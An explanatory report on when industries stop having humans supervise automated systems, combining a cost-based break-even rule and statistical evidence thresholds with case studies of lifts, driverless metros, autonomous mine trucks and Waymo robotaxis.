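# Why some industries let AI work unsupervised sooner than others

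## What it means to remove the human, and when it pays

An organisation that introduces an automated system usually keeps a person beside it for a while to approve its actions, watch it, or stop it when something goes wrong. How long that person stays varies greatly between industries. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, while passenger jets that can land themselves in poor visibility still have two pilots. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Forces That Shape AI's Uneven Progress* attributes such differences to "friction factors" beyond raw capability, including how much error a task tolerates, how closely the law regulates it, how much judgement it takes, whether customers want the assurance of a human being, and inertia.

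A list like that doesn't show how the candidates trade off against one another. Most of them fit into a short calculation of when a second look is worthwhile. The same calculation helps explain why an industry with a reliable system may still need years to prove that the system is reliable.

### In the loop, on the loop, unsupervised

In this report, a supervisor is anyone who approves, watches or can stop what an automated system does. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. For example, an email program drafts a reply and waits for its user to press "send". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when a car holds its lane and speed on a motorway while the driver watches the road. In unsupervised, or autonomous, operation, nobody watches each action as it happens. A spam filter works this way when it diverts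 messages.

People who ask for "a human in the loop" may have quite different jobs in mind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, human feedback becomes training material.

Moving a human from in the loop to on the loop lets work continue without them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts an account by Baum and Laux in which a human in the loop is a necessary part of the process, which produces no output without them, while a human on the loop stands outside the process and corrects it. The absence of a human on the loop therefore changes nothing until something goes wrong. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends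 human approval of each action where decisions are discrete and far apart, such as planning a trajectory, and suggests that leaving the human out may be justified where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

Unsupervised systems still have people behind them. Engineers decide how suspicious a message must look before the spam filter diverts it, users retrieve the occasional invoice from the junk folder, and somebody reads the complaints. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* separates real-time monitoring from periodic review of logs and audits, and predicts that periodic review will spread because it scales better as systems act more independently. It classifies log review as human-on-the-loop work. But if the test is whether anybody watches each action, a system that people only audit afterwards is unsupervised, and the auditors are part of what makes that tolerable.

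Practitioners tend to expect human oversight to loosen gradually. Nearly all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to human on the loop as confidence builds. One, discussing the energy industry, wondered how to "incrementally release the human".

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a system makes an error with probability p on each case, and that each error which gets through causes a loss L. A supervisor who reviews the case notices and corrects a share q of the errors, the catch rate, and each review costs c. Without review the expected loss per case is p·L. With review it falls to p·(1 − q)·L, but the organisation also pays c. Review therefore pays when

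p·q·L > c

Suppose a shop's software grants refunds with an error rate of p = 2%, reviewers catch a share q = 0.7 of the errors, each error loses L = $50, and each review costs c = $2. Review saves 0.02 × 0.7 × $50 = $0.70 per refund, which is less than it costs. It would pay only if the software got more than about 5.7% of refunds wrong. For a clinical decision with p = 0.5%, the same catch rate, L = $200,000 and c = $30, the error rate is a quarter of the refund software's, but review saves $700 per case, more than twenty times its cost. Review would stop paying only if errors were rarer than about 1 in 4,700. All these figures are invented for illustration.

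The rule is old. The quality-control expert W. E. Deming gave a factory version in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, which Michel Baudin recounts in his blog post *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017). Under Deming's rule, a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defectives exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspect none. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same comparison, called the cost-loss model, to AI answers. If an answer has a 30% chance of a fault, a human check is worth having if it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 40%. Both versions assume that the checker misses nothing. Lonkar (2026) drops that assumption in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* and proves that review beats immediate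 acceptance exactly when the machine's error probability exceeds the error probability after review plus the ratio of review cost to loss. This is equivalent to the inequality above if the only errors left after review are those the reviewer missed.

If all cases look alike, the rule is to review all of them or none, because whatever makes one review worthwhile makes every review worthwhile. Deming derived his criterion before the book came out, and in 1985 Papadakis compared it with several manufacturing examples and found that practice followed it, with savings where it called for full inspection. Deming hoped factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of the examples they had not managed this over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. AI checkers show a similar all-or-nothing habit. *Counting the Bandages* (2026)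 gave an AI reviewer drafts to check and told it the error rate. A full check counted as 27 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. The reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing, and it switched near the break-even point. Partial checks had some value in that experiment, so this was not the best policy.

Real cases are rarely alike, however, so an organisation can send only the risky ones to a person. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that the cheapest policy under a fixed review budget is to rank cases by the expected saving from review, then review them from the highest down until the saving reaches zero. Supervision can therefore shrink case by case within a workflow long before anyone declares it autonomous.

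Checking a random sample removes few errors, but it can reveal that a process has changed. Baudin's blog gives the example of a supplier that delivers 1,000 parts a day and has had three defective parts in its last million. An uninspected delivery has a 99.6% probability of being free of defects. Testing 260 of its parts raises that to 99.7%, and reaching 99.9% takes 760. But at that level of quality, a single defective part is strong evidence that the supplier's process has changed, and reason enough to go back to inspecting everything. Audits of unsupervised AI can likewise show when to bring back human supervision.

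### When the supervisor makes things worse

The rule so far treats the supervisor as someone who can miss errors but never adds any. Lonkar asks evaluators to count correct machine output that a reviewer needlessly changes, alongside errors caught, errors accepted and cases passed on for a further opinion. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly overrides a share r of correct outputs, at a loss M each time. The net value of review per case becomes

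p·q·L − (1 − p)·r·M − c

In the clinical example, with M also at $200,000, a reviewer who overrides just 0.4% of correct decisions loses about $796 per case through those overrides, saves $700 and costs $30, for a net loss of about $126. Even free review would not help, because the reviewer raises the error rate from 0.5% to about 0.55%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* gives the general condition that handing cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on those cases than the system is.

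Wrong overrides matter more as systems improve, because the benefit of review shrinks as the error rate p falls, while the harm from wrong overrides hardly changes. If a reviewer wrongly overrides just one in a thousand correct clinical decisions, the break-even error rate rises from 1 in 4,700 to about 1 in 610. The same reviewer can therefore make a mediocre system safer and a very good one more harmful. The error rate at which review starts to do more harm than good depends on q and r, which have been measured for drivers and radiologists, among others.

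The catch rate and cost of a review depend partly on how hard the reviewer chooses to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, with diminishing returns to checking. The worker's payoff is linear in how much they delegate, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny change in the worker's or the AI's ability can therefore switch the worker abruptly from doing the task to delegating it, with or without checks. Since the worker bears only part of the loss from failure, skipping the checks can be rational for the worker but bad for the employer. The AI may then be working unsupervised even though the organisation officially has a human checking it.

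The review cost c includes more than the reviewer's wage. *Queue & AI* (2026) also counts the delay each review causes for everything else in the queue, and finds that a review is worthwhile only if the risk of error exceeds a threshold that depends on this congestion cost. A busy department should therefore let more work through unreviewed than a quiet one using the same software.

### Proving that errors are rare

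The refund shop needs far fewer cases than the clinic to show that review no longer pays. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p. An organisation therefore needs about 3/p cases without an error before it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, Lonkar puts the exact requirement at about 2,995 cases. The clinic must show a rate below 1 in 4,700, which takes about 14,000 cases. The refund software only has to show a rate below 5.7%, which takes about 50.

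In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned surgeons who reported complication rates of zero that after n operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. The same rule applies to AI testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 test prompts rules out only rates above about 1 in 174. A model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would produce none in a widely used 313-prompt test 73% of the time.

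Together, the two rules give the number of error-free cases needed to justify removing the supervisor. Review stops being worth its cost when p falls to c/(q·L), so that number is about 3·q·L/c. It grows in direct proportion to L, the loss from an error. The rare, grave errors that people most want proof against take the longest to rule out.

These figures are best cases. One error in the run raises the clinic's requirement from 14,000 cases to about 22,000. Lonkar warns that cases which resemble one another, such as pages from one bank statement, carry less information than their number suggests. Someone must also find out whether each output was right, which may take a second for a sum and years for a diagnosis. After a substantial software update, the evidence already collected is about a system the organisation no longer runs. These problems are worse for organisations that handle few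 cases. At 100 cases a day, the clinic would need 140 days to collect its 14,000, and about 82 years if the public insisted on an error rate below one in a million.

### Where each factor enters

Fault tolerance, meaning how well an activity absorbs an error, is part of L. An error does little harm if it is small, quickly noticed, reversible or contained. A low L weakens the case for human review and reduces the evidence needed to justify removing it. For example, when a spam filter misfiles a legitimate email, the user can retrieve it from the spam folder.

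Verification cost affects both c and q, because a reviewer with too little time catches less. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that AI agents often lower the cost of calling up and combining capabilities more than the cost of defending the output, particularly where judging it takes expertise and context. The paper adds that this gap should narrow wherever checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it. When checks are expensive, an industry may drop its supervisors because it cannot afford them. It may also keep them, because the 3/p clean cases needed to show that the system is safe are expensive to collect too.

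Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, helps determine which of these happens. It sets the share of L that the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work, has to pay. A firm that pays the whole $200,000 in the clinical example gains $700 from each $30 review. A firm that pays less than about 4.3% of the harm gains less than $30, so it has a financial reason to stop reviewing, though patients are no safer than before. Liability laws vary a good deal in how much of the loss they shift onto the deployer.

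A human-presence rule is a law or regulation that requires a person to do, approve or attend the task. It rules out zero review even when the inequality favors it. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* worked on defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions and so blocks the step to human on the loop regardless of technical capability. The arithmetic still gives the cost of such a rule, which would be $1.30 per refund for the refund shop.

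Risk tolerance is the highest p that the public, regulators or customers will accept, and it can differ from the break-even p. A regulator may require 1 in 100,000 where the break-even calculation gives 1 in 4,700, which raises the number of clean cases needed from 14,000 to 300,000. The standard of comparison matters as much as the number. The break-even rule compares a system under review with the same system on its own, and ignores the error rate of the people who used to do the work. Whatever the values of L and c, the rule can't determine whether a machine has to be better than an average worker, better than a careful one, or perfect.

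Resistance from workers and the public, such as a strike or a protest, does not change any of the quantities in the formula. It works through politics, by winning a rule that a human must be present or by lowering the error rate that a regulator will accept, and it can succeed even in an industry where the formula favours automation.

### A theory of unchecked deployment

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) centers its model on the clinical firm that stops reviewing because others bear the harm. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI agents with broad freedom to act. The model compares two costs for every task in the economy. The cost to automate falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, and is higher for more complex tasks. The cost to verify is the expert's wage multiplied by the feedback latency, the time until the outcome is known,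 and divided by the expert's stock of experience. That time may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a bad venture-capital investment, and the verifier is answerable throughout for a result nobody can yet see.

A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the human wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than B, the most it will pay for safety. The two thresholds divide all tasks into four zones.

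| | Verification within budget | Verification over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Machine cheaper than the wage | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Machine dearer than the wage | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Growth in computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but nothing comparable moves them from right to left, because verification depends on human time and experience. Catalini and colleagues add that automation removes the junior work through which people gain that experience, so the right-hand column may grow.

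What firms do in the Runaway Risk Zone depends on the liability wedge, ℓ, the price a firm actually pays for unverified risk, whether through the courts, insurance premiums or its reputation. In the model the firm chooses B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ·(1 − τ)·(1 − s)·N

where C(B) is what it spends on verification, N the volume of agents it deploys, s the share of their output that people can verify (which rises with B), and τ a measure of how well the agents' behaviour matches human intent. A higher ℓ raises the best budget, and so does a larger deployment; better-behaved agents lower it. As ℓ approaches zero the budget collapses to the minimum feasible, and firms fill the zone with unmonitored agents while others carry the risk. Competition makes this worse, because tools and precedents from one firm's checking benefit its rivals as well. The model's prediction is that expert verifiers keep their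 place where failure is expensive for the deployer, with health care, financial services and defence as the examples. Even there, volume forces them to check samples instead of everything.

This is a theoretical model, and it doesn't estimate how fast any industry will move. The core model takes wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given. Catalini and colleagues only sketch the part on liability and leave the full treatment to a later version. They assume that AI cannot take over the checking because an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks. That is plausible, but the size of the penalty is also an assumption. More experience makes verification cheaper in the core model, but more expensive in an extension where experts' wages rise faster than their experience. The direction in any given industry therefore depends on its labour market.

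The harder problem for comparing industries is that the map barely accounts for reliability. The error rate enters through τ, a single number for the whole system that doesn't vary by task. A machine that errs once in ten million cases, on a task that is very expensive for people to check, lands in the Runaway Risk Zone next to one that errs once in ten. The break-even rule treats the two very differently, provided that someone has been able to establish their error rates.

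## Lifts, metro trains and mine trucks: automation in closed spaces

An organisation can make an automated system more reliable by improving the system or by simplifying the place where it works. Lifts, driverless metro trains and autonomous mine trucks rely heavily on simple surroundings. A lift runs in a shaft behind doors, a metro train on a track that no other traffic crosses, and a mine truck on private roads whose owner decides who may enter. All three can now work without a driver or operator on board, but decades passed between the first unsupervised machines and their general use.

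### Lifts: the strike and the push button

The driverless lifts of 1900 could not have done the operators' work in a busy building. The popular explanation is that fear kept operators in lifts for half a century and a strike then removed them, and both the fear and the strike were real. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), an American radio piece, reports that the industry had a driverless lift by 1900 and that "people hated it". In 1945 New York's operators went on strike, building owners demanded a change, and advertisements showing children and grandmothers pressing the buttons won the public over.

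The architectural historian Lee Gray traces the technology in Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. In 1886 the Boston engineer John Clark filed a patent for a lift that moved for as long as the user held down a button. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design had a button for each floor, and one push sent the car to that floor and stopped it there. A switch under the floor of the car disabled the buttons on the landings while anyone was aboard, so the lift served one passenger or one group at a time. Cyprien Mailloux, who patented another system in 1895, intended it for unskilled users, especially in private houses. According to Elevator World, the first operatorless lifts were installed in private houses, and small apartment buildings followed.

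Office towers needed much more automation. Gray (2023) counts eight steps that a passenger had to perform, including opening and closing the doors by hand, and the car stopped level with the floor reliably only at low speed. Engineers solved the levelling problem in the early 1920s. In 1925 three Otis engineers filed patents for what became known as collective control, in which a lift stored several calls and picked up everyone travelling in the same direction. The passenger-operated version still had manual doors, and owners of busy buildings typically did not use it. The version for busy buildings kept an operator, who pressed the buttons for passengers and closed the doors. Some owners instead fitted a switch that let them employ an operator for the rush hours and let passengers run the lift during the rest of the day.

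Owners already had a financial motive to go further, but they lacked a lift that could handle crowds by itself. In 1927 an Otis representative calculated that two lifts running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year in total. When Otis installed an electronically controlled system in an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois, the company told Time, in *Goods & Services*, that self-service lifts had become practical in busy offices for the first time. The system sent more cars up in the morning and down at the end of the day, and cost only 2.5% more to install than cars with operators. Fully automatic lifts came into general use only from 1950, according to Fosburg's *Elevators*, and by 1960 builders rarely installed one that needed an operator.

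Even people in the trade had doubts at first. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes a patent that Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, filed in May 1950. He thought lifts without operators were impractical in busy offices. He proposed that operators at a console on the ground floor watch the cars by closed-circuit television, ask passengers where they were going and press the buttons for them.

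Passengers' fear did delay the change to automatic lifts. Gray's *Talking Elevators*, in Elevator World, quotes a 1954 *New Yorker* article which reported that operators would run the new lifts until owners were convinced that tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. Some lifts therefore kept an operator for a while although they could run without one. Westinghouse introduced a recorded voice that year to guide and calm passengers, and Otis followed in 1955. The operators' unions appealed to a different fear. In a 1950s press clipping reproduced by Pessimists Archive, the president of a local union with 4,000 members argues that operators protected tenants from assault, robbery and murder.

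People still had that worry after they stopped fearing the machinery. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) describes young women in New York who would not board an empty car and buildings where the doorman watched the lifts on a screen. In those buildings, the person on watch had moved from the car to the lobby and now supervised the passengers.

The strike is harder to connect to the operators' disappearance. It lasted six days in September 1945 and kept about 1.5 million people from work, according to 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, the union's own account. Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945) reported on the fifth day that both sides had accepted arbitration, and the union got a ten-year peace agreement. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 87,000 lift operators in 1940, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. Counts taken every ten years cannot date the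 peak exactly, but they do rule out a collapse straight after the strike. The strike probably made New York's owners keener to do without operators, but they could do so only when they could buy a suitable lift, and most then took years to switch.

The Empire State Building, an example of the delay, had 74 lifts and 100 operators in late 1963, when it was about to start converting to automatic lifts. Its managers planned to have 58 automatic lifts working by the end of 1965, at a cost of $2 million, and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. That implies savings of at least $400,000 a year, or about $6,150 per operator. Operatorless lifts cost only 2.5% more than the alternative in a new building, but converting an old one cost millions. The union's president said the city had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963.

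The lift operator's job did eventually disappear, which is unusual. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports the economist James Bessen's finding that automation has eliminated only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, that of lift operator.

### Metro trains: easier to build than to convert

Railway engineers grade automation by which tasks staff still perform. In grade 1 (GoA1), a driver runs the train, and the signalling system intervenes if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal. In GoA2, the train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab works the doors, starts the train and handles problems. In GoA3, nobody sits at the front, but an attendant on board works the doors and can take over in an emergency. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by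 2025* defines GoA4 as unattended operation. A GoA2 driver is in the loop at each station, where the train leaves only on the driver's command, and on the loop between stations. A GoA4 train is unsupervised, though staff in a control room respond when something goes wrong.

The first driverless lines opened in 1981. By the end of 2023, driverless lines ran in 60 cities and totalled 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro network, up from 6% in 2013, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). A separate study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, summarised in Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*, found only 1,686 km, or 9%. On either count, about nine-tenths of the world's metro length still has staff on its trains.

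UITP expects full automation to become the mainstream design for new lines. Its figures suggest that builders are shifting towards it, but most of the length added by 2023 was still not fully automated. Between 2013 and 2020 the world added about 6,400 km of metro, while driverless length grew by about 600 km. Between 2020 and 2023 it added about 3,200 km, and driverless length grew by about 1,000 km. Driverless lines therefore made up at most a tenth of new construction in the first period and a third in the second, and less if some of the growth came from converting old lines. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) projected that the 1,026 km of 2018 would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to schedule, but the actual length only slightly more than doubled.

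The builder of a new metro line can choose trains, signalling and stations that work together. Gulf News' *Top 15 longest driverless Metro systems in 2025* describes two such systems. Riyadh's six lines, 176 km in all, use communications-based train control. Trains and trackside equipment exchange data continuously, which lets software control speed and spacing. Dubai's driverless lines have platform screen doors, a barrier along the platform edge that opens only when a train is there. By keeping people off the track, the barrier replaces one of the driver's most important jobs, which is watching for them.

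On an old metro line, a driver watching the track may be the only protection at dozens of platforms. To convert the line, the operator must put barriers or sensors on every platform, including curved ones and ones too weak to support doors. It must also replace the signalling and either buy new trains or refit the ones it has. If the line is to stay open, most of this work must be done in the few hours each night when no trains run, and the new equipment has to work alongside the old for a time. Drivers and their unions may also oppose conversion because it threatens jobs, whereas a new line has no existing drivers to displace. Paris converted line 1, its oldest, but an operator whose trains and signals will last another twenty years has little reason to convert soon.

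If this account is right, driverless operation should be most common where most of the network is new. UITP's regional figures mostly fit. The metro network of the Middle East and North Africa more than tripled between 2010 and 2023, and about 23% of it is driverless. North America's grew by 9%, and about 7% of it is driverless. Europe is the exception, because its network grew by only 13%, yet about 12% of it is driverless, the same share as in fast-growing Asia-Pacific. France has the third-longest driverless network of any country, so the choices of cities and governments clearly matter as well as the age of the tunnels.

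According to UITP and Roland Berger, the roughly 50 driverless metro projects under way in 2023 would add 1,751 km and bring the driverless total to more than 3,400 km by 2030. More than four-fifths of the metro network would still have staff on its trains.

### Mine trucks: a road system with one owner

Haul trucks in an open-pit mine carry rock from the shovels to a crusher or a dump, over the same few roads, day and night. To run them without drivers, the mine first maps its roads and loading points. Each truck tracks its position precisely and uses sensors to detect obstacles. Central dispatch software sends it a destination and a route over a wireless network, and the truck follows the route while keeping its distance from other trucks. Controllers in a command centre step in when something unusual happens. The mine also keeps ordinary traffic out of the area, so the trucks seldom meet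 people or human-driven vehicles.

Pitts, in the mining trade magazine *Skillings*, describes how Freeport-McMoRan converted its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona to driverless trucks. Starting in 2023, the company built a command centre, upgraded its communications network, widened the roads and set up an isolated zone for the trucks. By August 2025 all 33 driverless trucks were running, while seven staffed trucks worked in a separate area and were due to leave service at the end of the year. Freeport said it had kept more than 200 drivers by retraining them or moving them to other jobs, such as operating shovels. That is about five drivers for each of the 40 trucks, which shows how much labour a truck needs to run around the clock and how much a mine can save by automating it.

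Resources Review reports that Komatsu, the Japanese equipment maker, launched the first commercial system for autonomous mine trucks in 2008. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large autonomous truck, which carries 290 tonnes, at a gold mine in Nevada; Pitts dates the announcement to April 2026. The company took more than 17 years to reach 900 trucks, in October 2025, and about six months to add the next 100.

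The number of autonomous haul trucks worldwide rose from 2,080 in July 2024 to 3,832 in July 2025, according to Mining Technology. China accounted for 87% of the increase, going from 562 to 2,090. In the rest of the world the number grew by about 15%, from 1,518 to 1,742, and Australia, the second-largest user, added 97. The number of trucks has probably grown faster than the tonnage they move, because some Chinese trucks are much smaller. Those at the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia carry up to 90 tonnes, less than a third of the load of Komatsu's thousandth autonomous truck. Mining Technology's forecast of close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030 looks low, because mines would then add fewer trucks in five and a half years than they did in the year to July 2025.

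Mining Technology does not count staffed haul trucks, so its figures do not show what share of the world's haulage is driverless. The share can be large at a single mine. The Bagdad mine was due to be fully driverless by the end of 2025, and the Baishihu coal mine in China has 420 autonomous trucks, the largest fleet at one site.

Nearly all the evidence on performance comes from companies that make or use the trucks. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2018 its autonomous trucks each worked about 700 hours more than its conventional ones and cost about 15% less to run. The extra hours are plausible, because a truck without a driver doesn't stop for shift changes or slow down when somebody is tired, but the estimate is old and Rio Tinto's own. The published evidence on safety is weaker. The head of Barrick, which runs the Nevada mine, says that autonomy supports safer jobs but gives no accident rate.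 Komatsu puts the "social impact" of its system in 2024 at $2.4 billion, using an accounting method for valuing a company's effects on society, but that figure can't replace injury statistics. Even without such statistics, it is clear that a truck with nobody in it can't injure its driver, and Yimin's trucks don't even have cabs.

### What a closed site changes, and what it does not

The owner of a closed site can lower both the error rate and the loss from each error. Separate roads and platform doors remove many of the situations that a machine might misjudge, so it makes fewer errors. They also keep people out of the way, so an error is more likely to damage a truck than to kill someone. Under the break-even rule, both changes favour removing the supervisor. The lower loss also reduces the evidence an owner needs. If fencing off a mine road cuts the average loss per error tenfold, the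 mine needs a tenth as many error-free trips to show that drivers cost more than the losses they prevent.

The supervisor in a haul truck is also one of the people most at risk. A driver in the cab may catch some of the system's errors, but would probably be the first person injured in a collision or rollover. A reviewer who checks medical images or loan applications from a desk faces no such danger, so this reason for removing the supervisor does not apply to office work.

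The owner also bears most of the consequences. The mine that saves a driver's wages by running an autonomous truck also loses production when the truck blocks a haul road. It therefore has less opportunity to save money by shifting risk onto strangers, the danger that Catalini and colleagues see in unchecked deployment. Accidents that hurt workers or passengers are an exception, because the company may bear only part of the cost. A driverless truck on a public motorway puts other road users at risk, and they have no say in the decision to run it.

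The owners still had to persuade people, though fewer of them. A mining company employs or hires nearly everyone in its pit, so it mainly has to deal with its own workforce. Freeport, for example, offered its drivers other jobs. Office tower owners had to satisfy tenants, who could move out, so for some years the owners kept operators in lifts that could run without them.

The owner of a closed site can avoid much of the long search for proof required in other industries, but has to pay for construction before the savings begin. It usually makes sense to do this when the old lifts, trains or trucks need replacing anyway, which may be decades away. Pitts notes that a mine also needs a fleet large enough to justify the infrastructure. A pit with a handful of trucks still needs a network, a control room and a protected zone, but saves far less in drivers' wages, so it may keep its drivers long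 after the technology has been proven elsewhere.

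## Robotaxis and trucks on public roads

A company that runs driverless vehicles on public roads can't fence out other traffic as a mine does, but it can limit its vehicles to certain roads, speeds and weather. It widens those limits as evidence accumulates. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* puts its paid rides at about 50,000 a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026.

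Almost all vehicles on public roads still have a driver. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. At their pace in the first half of 2026, they cover only about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive.

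### From safety driver to empty seat

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions). Nobody has built a Level 5 car. Many cars offer Level 2, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. A Level 3 car can drive without constant supervision in certain conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over when the car alerts them. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving without supervision within set limits.

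Engineers call those limits the operational design domain. Waymo's early service was limited to roads with speed limits up to 45 mph in part of suburban Phoenix. It could run at any hour, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the testing that led to this service. Waymo tested its software in simulation, on closed courses, and on public roads with a trained operator behind the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo added the event to a library of situations for testing later versions.

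The decision to remove the operator rests on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Waymo checks each new combination of software and hardware against its own acceptance criteria before release. It removed drivers gradually. In early 2020 it provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and only 5% to 10% of them had nobody behind the wheel. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company follows a similar sequence in new places, with closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads.

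People still help the cars from a distance. When a Waymo encounters something its software can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a remote worker a request for information. The worker might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round, but the software keeps driving, and remote workers don't watch each trip in case it goes wrong. Waymo cites an independent audit that found its remote assistance follows industry best practice and its cars are autonomous. The service also counts as unsupervised in this report's sense.

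Having cars call a small staff for help has two weaknesses compared with putting a driver in each car. A car that mistakes a closed road for an open one detects no problem, so it does not call. And an event that confuses many cars at once can produce more calls than the staff can answer.

### What the test drivers caught

Waymo's early operators are among the few supervisors whose usefulness anyone has tried to measure. Schwall and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, examined 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with operators on board, along with 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and 2020. For each takeover, they simulated what would have happened if the operator had done nothing, giving the same software the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data and letting it drive for a few more seconds. If the car's simulated path crossed that of another road user,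 they used a model of human reactions to estimate how that person would have braked or swerved, and counted a contact if the two still touched.

They counted 47 contacts, from a pedestrian walking into a stationary car to serious collisions. Twenty actually happened, and 27 happened only in simulation because the operator had averted them. Operators therefore averted 57% of the contacts, or 59% excluding the one collision with nobody behind the wheel. Brad Ideas' blog post *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety* gives 62%, which includes two collisions that did happen but would have been worse without the operator. The operators' catch rate q in the break-even rule was thus about 0.6. Without the operators, the cars would have had more than twice as many contacts.

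Preventing these contacts does not by itself make safety operators worth their wages. They averted one contact in about 226,000 miles. At an average speed of 20 mph and a wage of $25 an hour, both assumed for illustration, each averted contact cost about $280,000 in wages. More than half of the 29 simulated contacts were too gentle to be expected to hurt anybody, and only five would have set off an airbag, so most would have cost far less than $280,000. Operators might still be worth the money if they prevent one death in many millions of miles, but the study can't show whether they do because it recorded no severe collisions, real or simulated.

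Operators took over far more often than they needed to. Fewer than one takeover in a thousand averted a contact, which implies at least 29,000 takeovers in the year. Most had nothing to do with safety. A needless takeover usually interrupts automated driving for only a few seconds, so an operator can be wrong nearly every time without making the car more dangerous, unlike a reviewer who wrongly overrides the AI in the clinical example.

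The figure of about 0.6 depends on Waymo's own simulations and its 2019 software, and it describes trained operators whose only job was to watch. An ordinary owner would probably catch less than these operators did. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising a Level 2 car wears down attention and that many drivers trust such systems too much. Nearly all the contacts began with somebody else's mistake, such as running a stop sign, and the Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove* reports that the operators were better than the software at anticipating such mistakes.

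### The 275-million-mile test

The same study shows that a test fleet can provide little evidence about deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a 2016 calculation by the research organisation RAND of how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the 3/p rule again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

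Waymo has driven almost as far as RAND's test requires. Its 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 include 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. But the test allows no deaths, whoever caused them, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's total also pools several generations of software and hardware, while RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is an average for all American roads, including rural highways that Waymo's taxis don't use. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare death rates, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

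Injuries are much easier to assess because they are more common. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone. A driverless fleet that drove about 14 million miles without such a crash could show that it was no worse than human drivers. For crashes with any reported injury, the human rate is 3.77 per million miles, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough.

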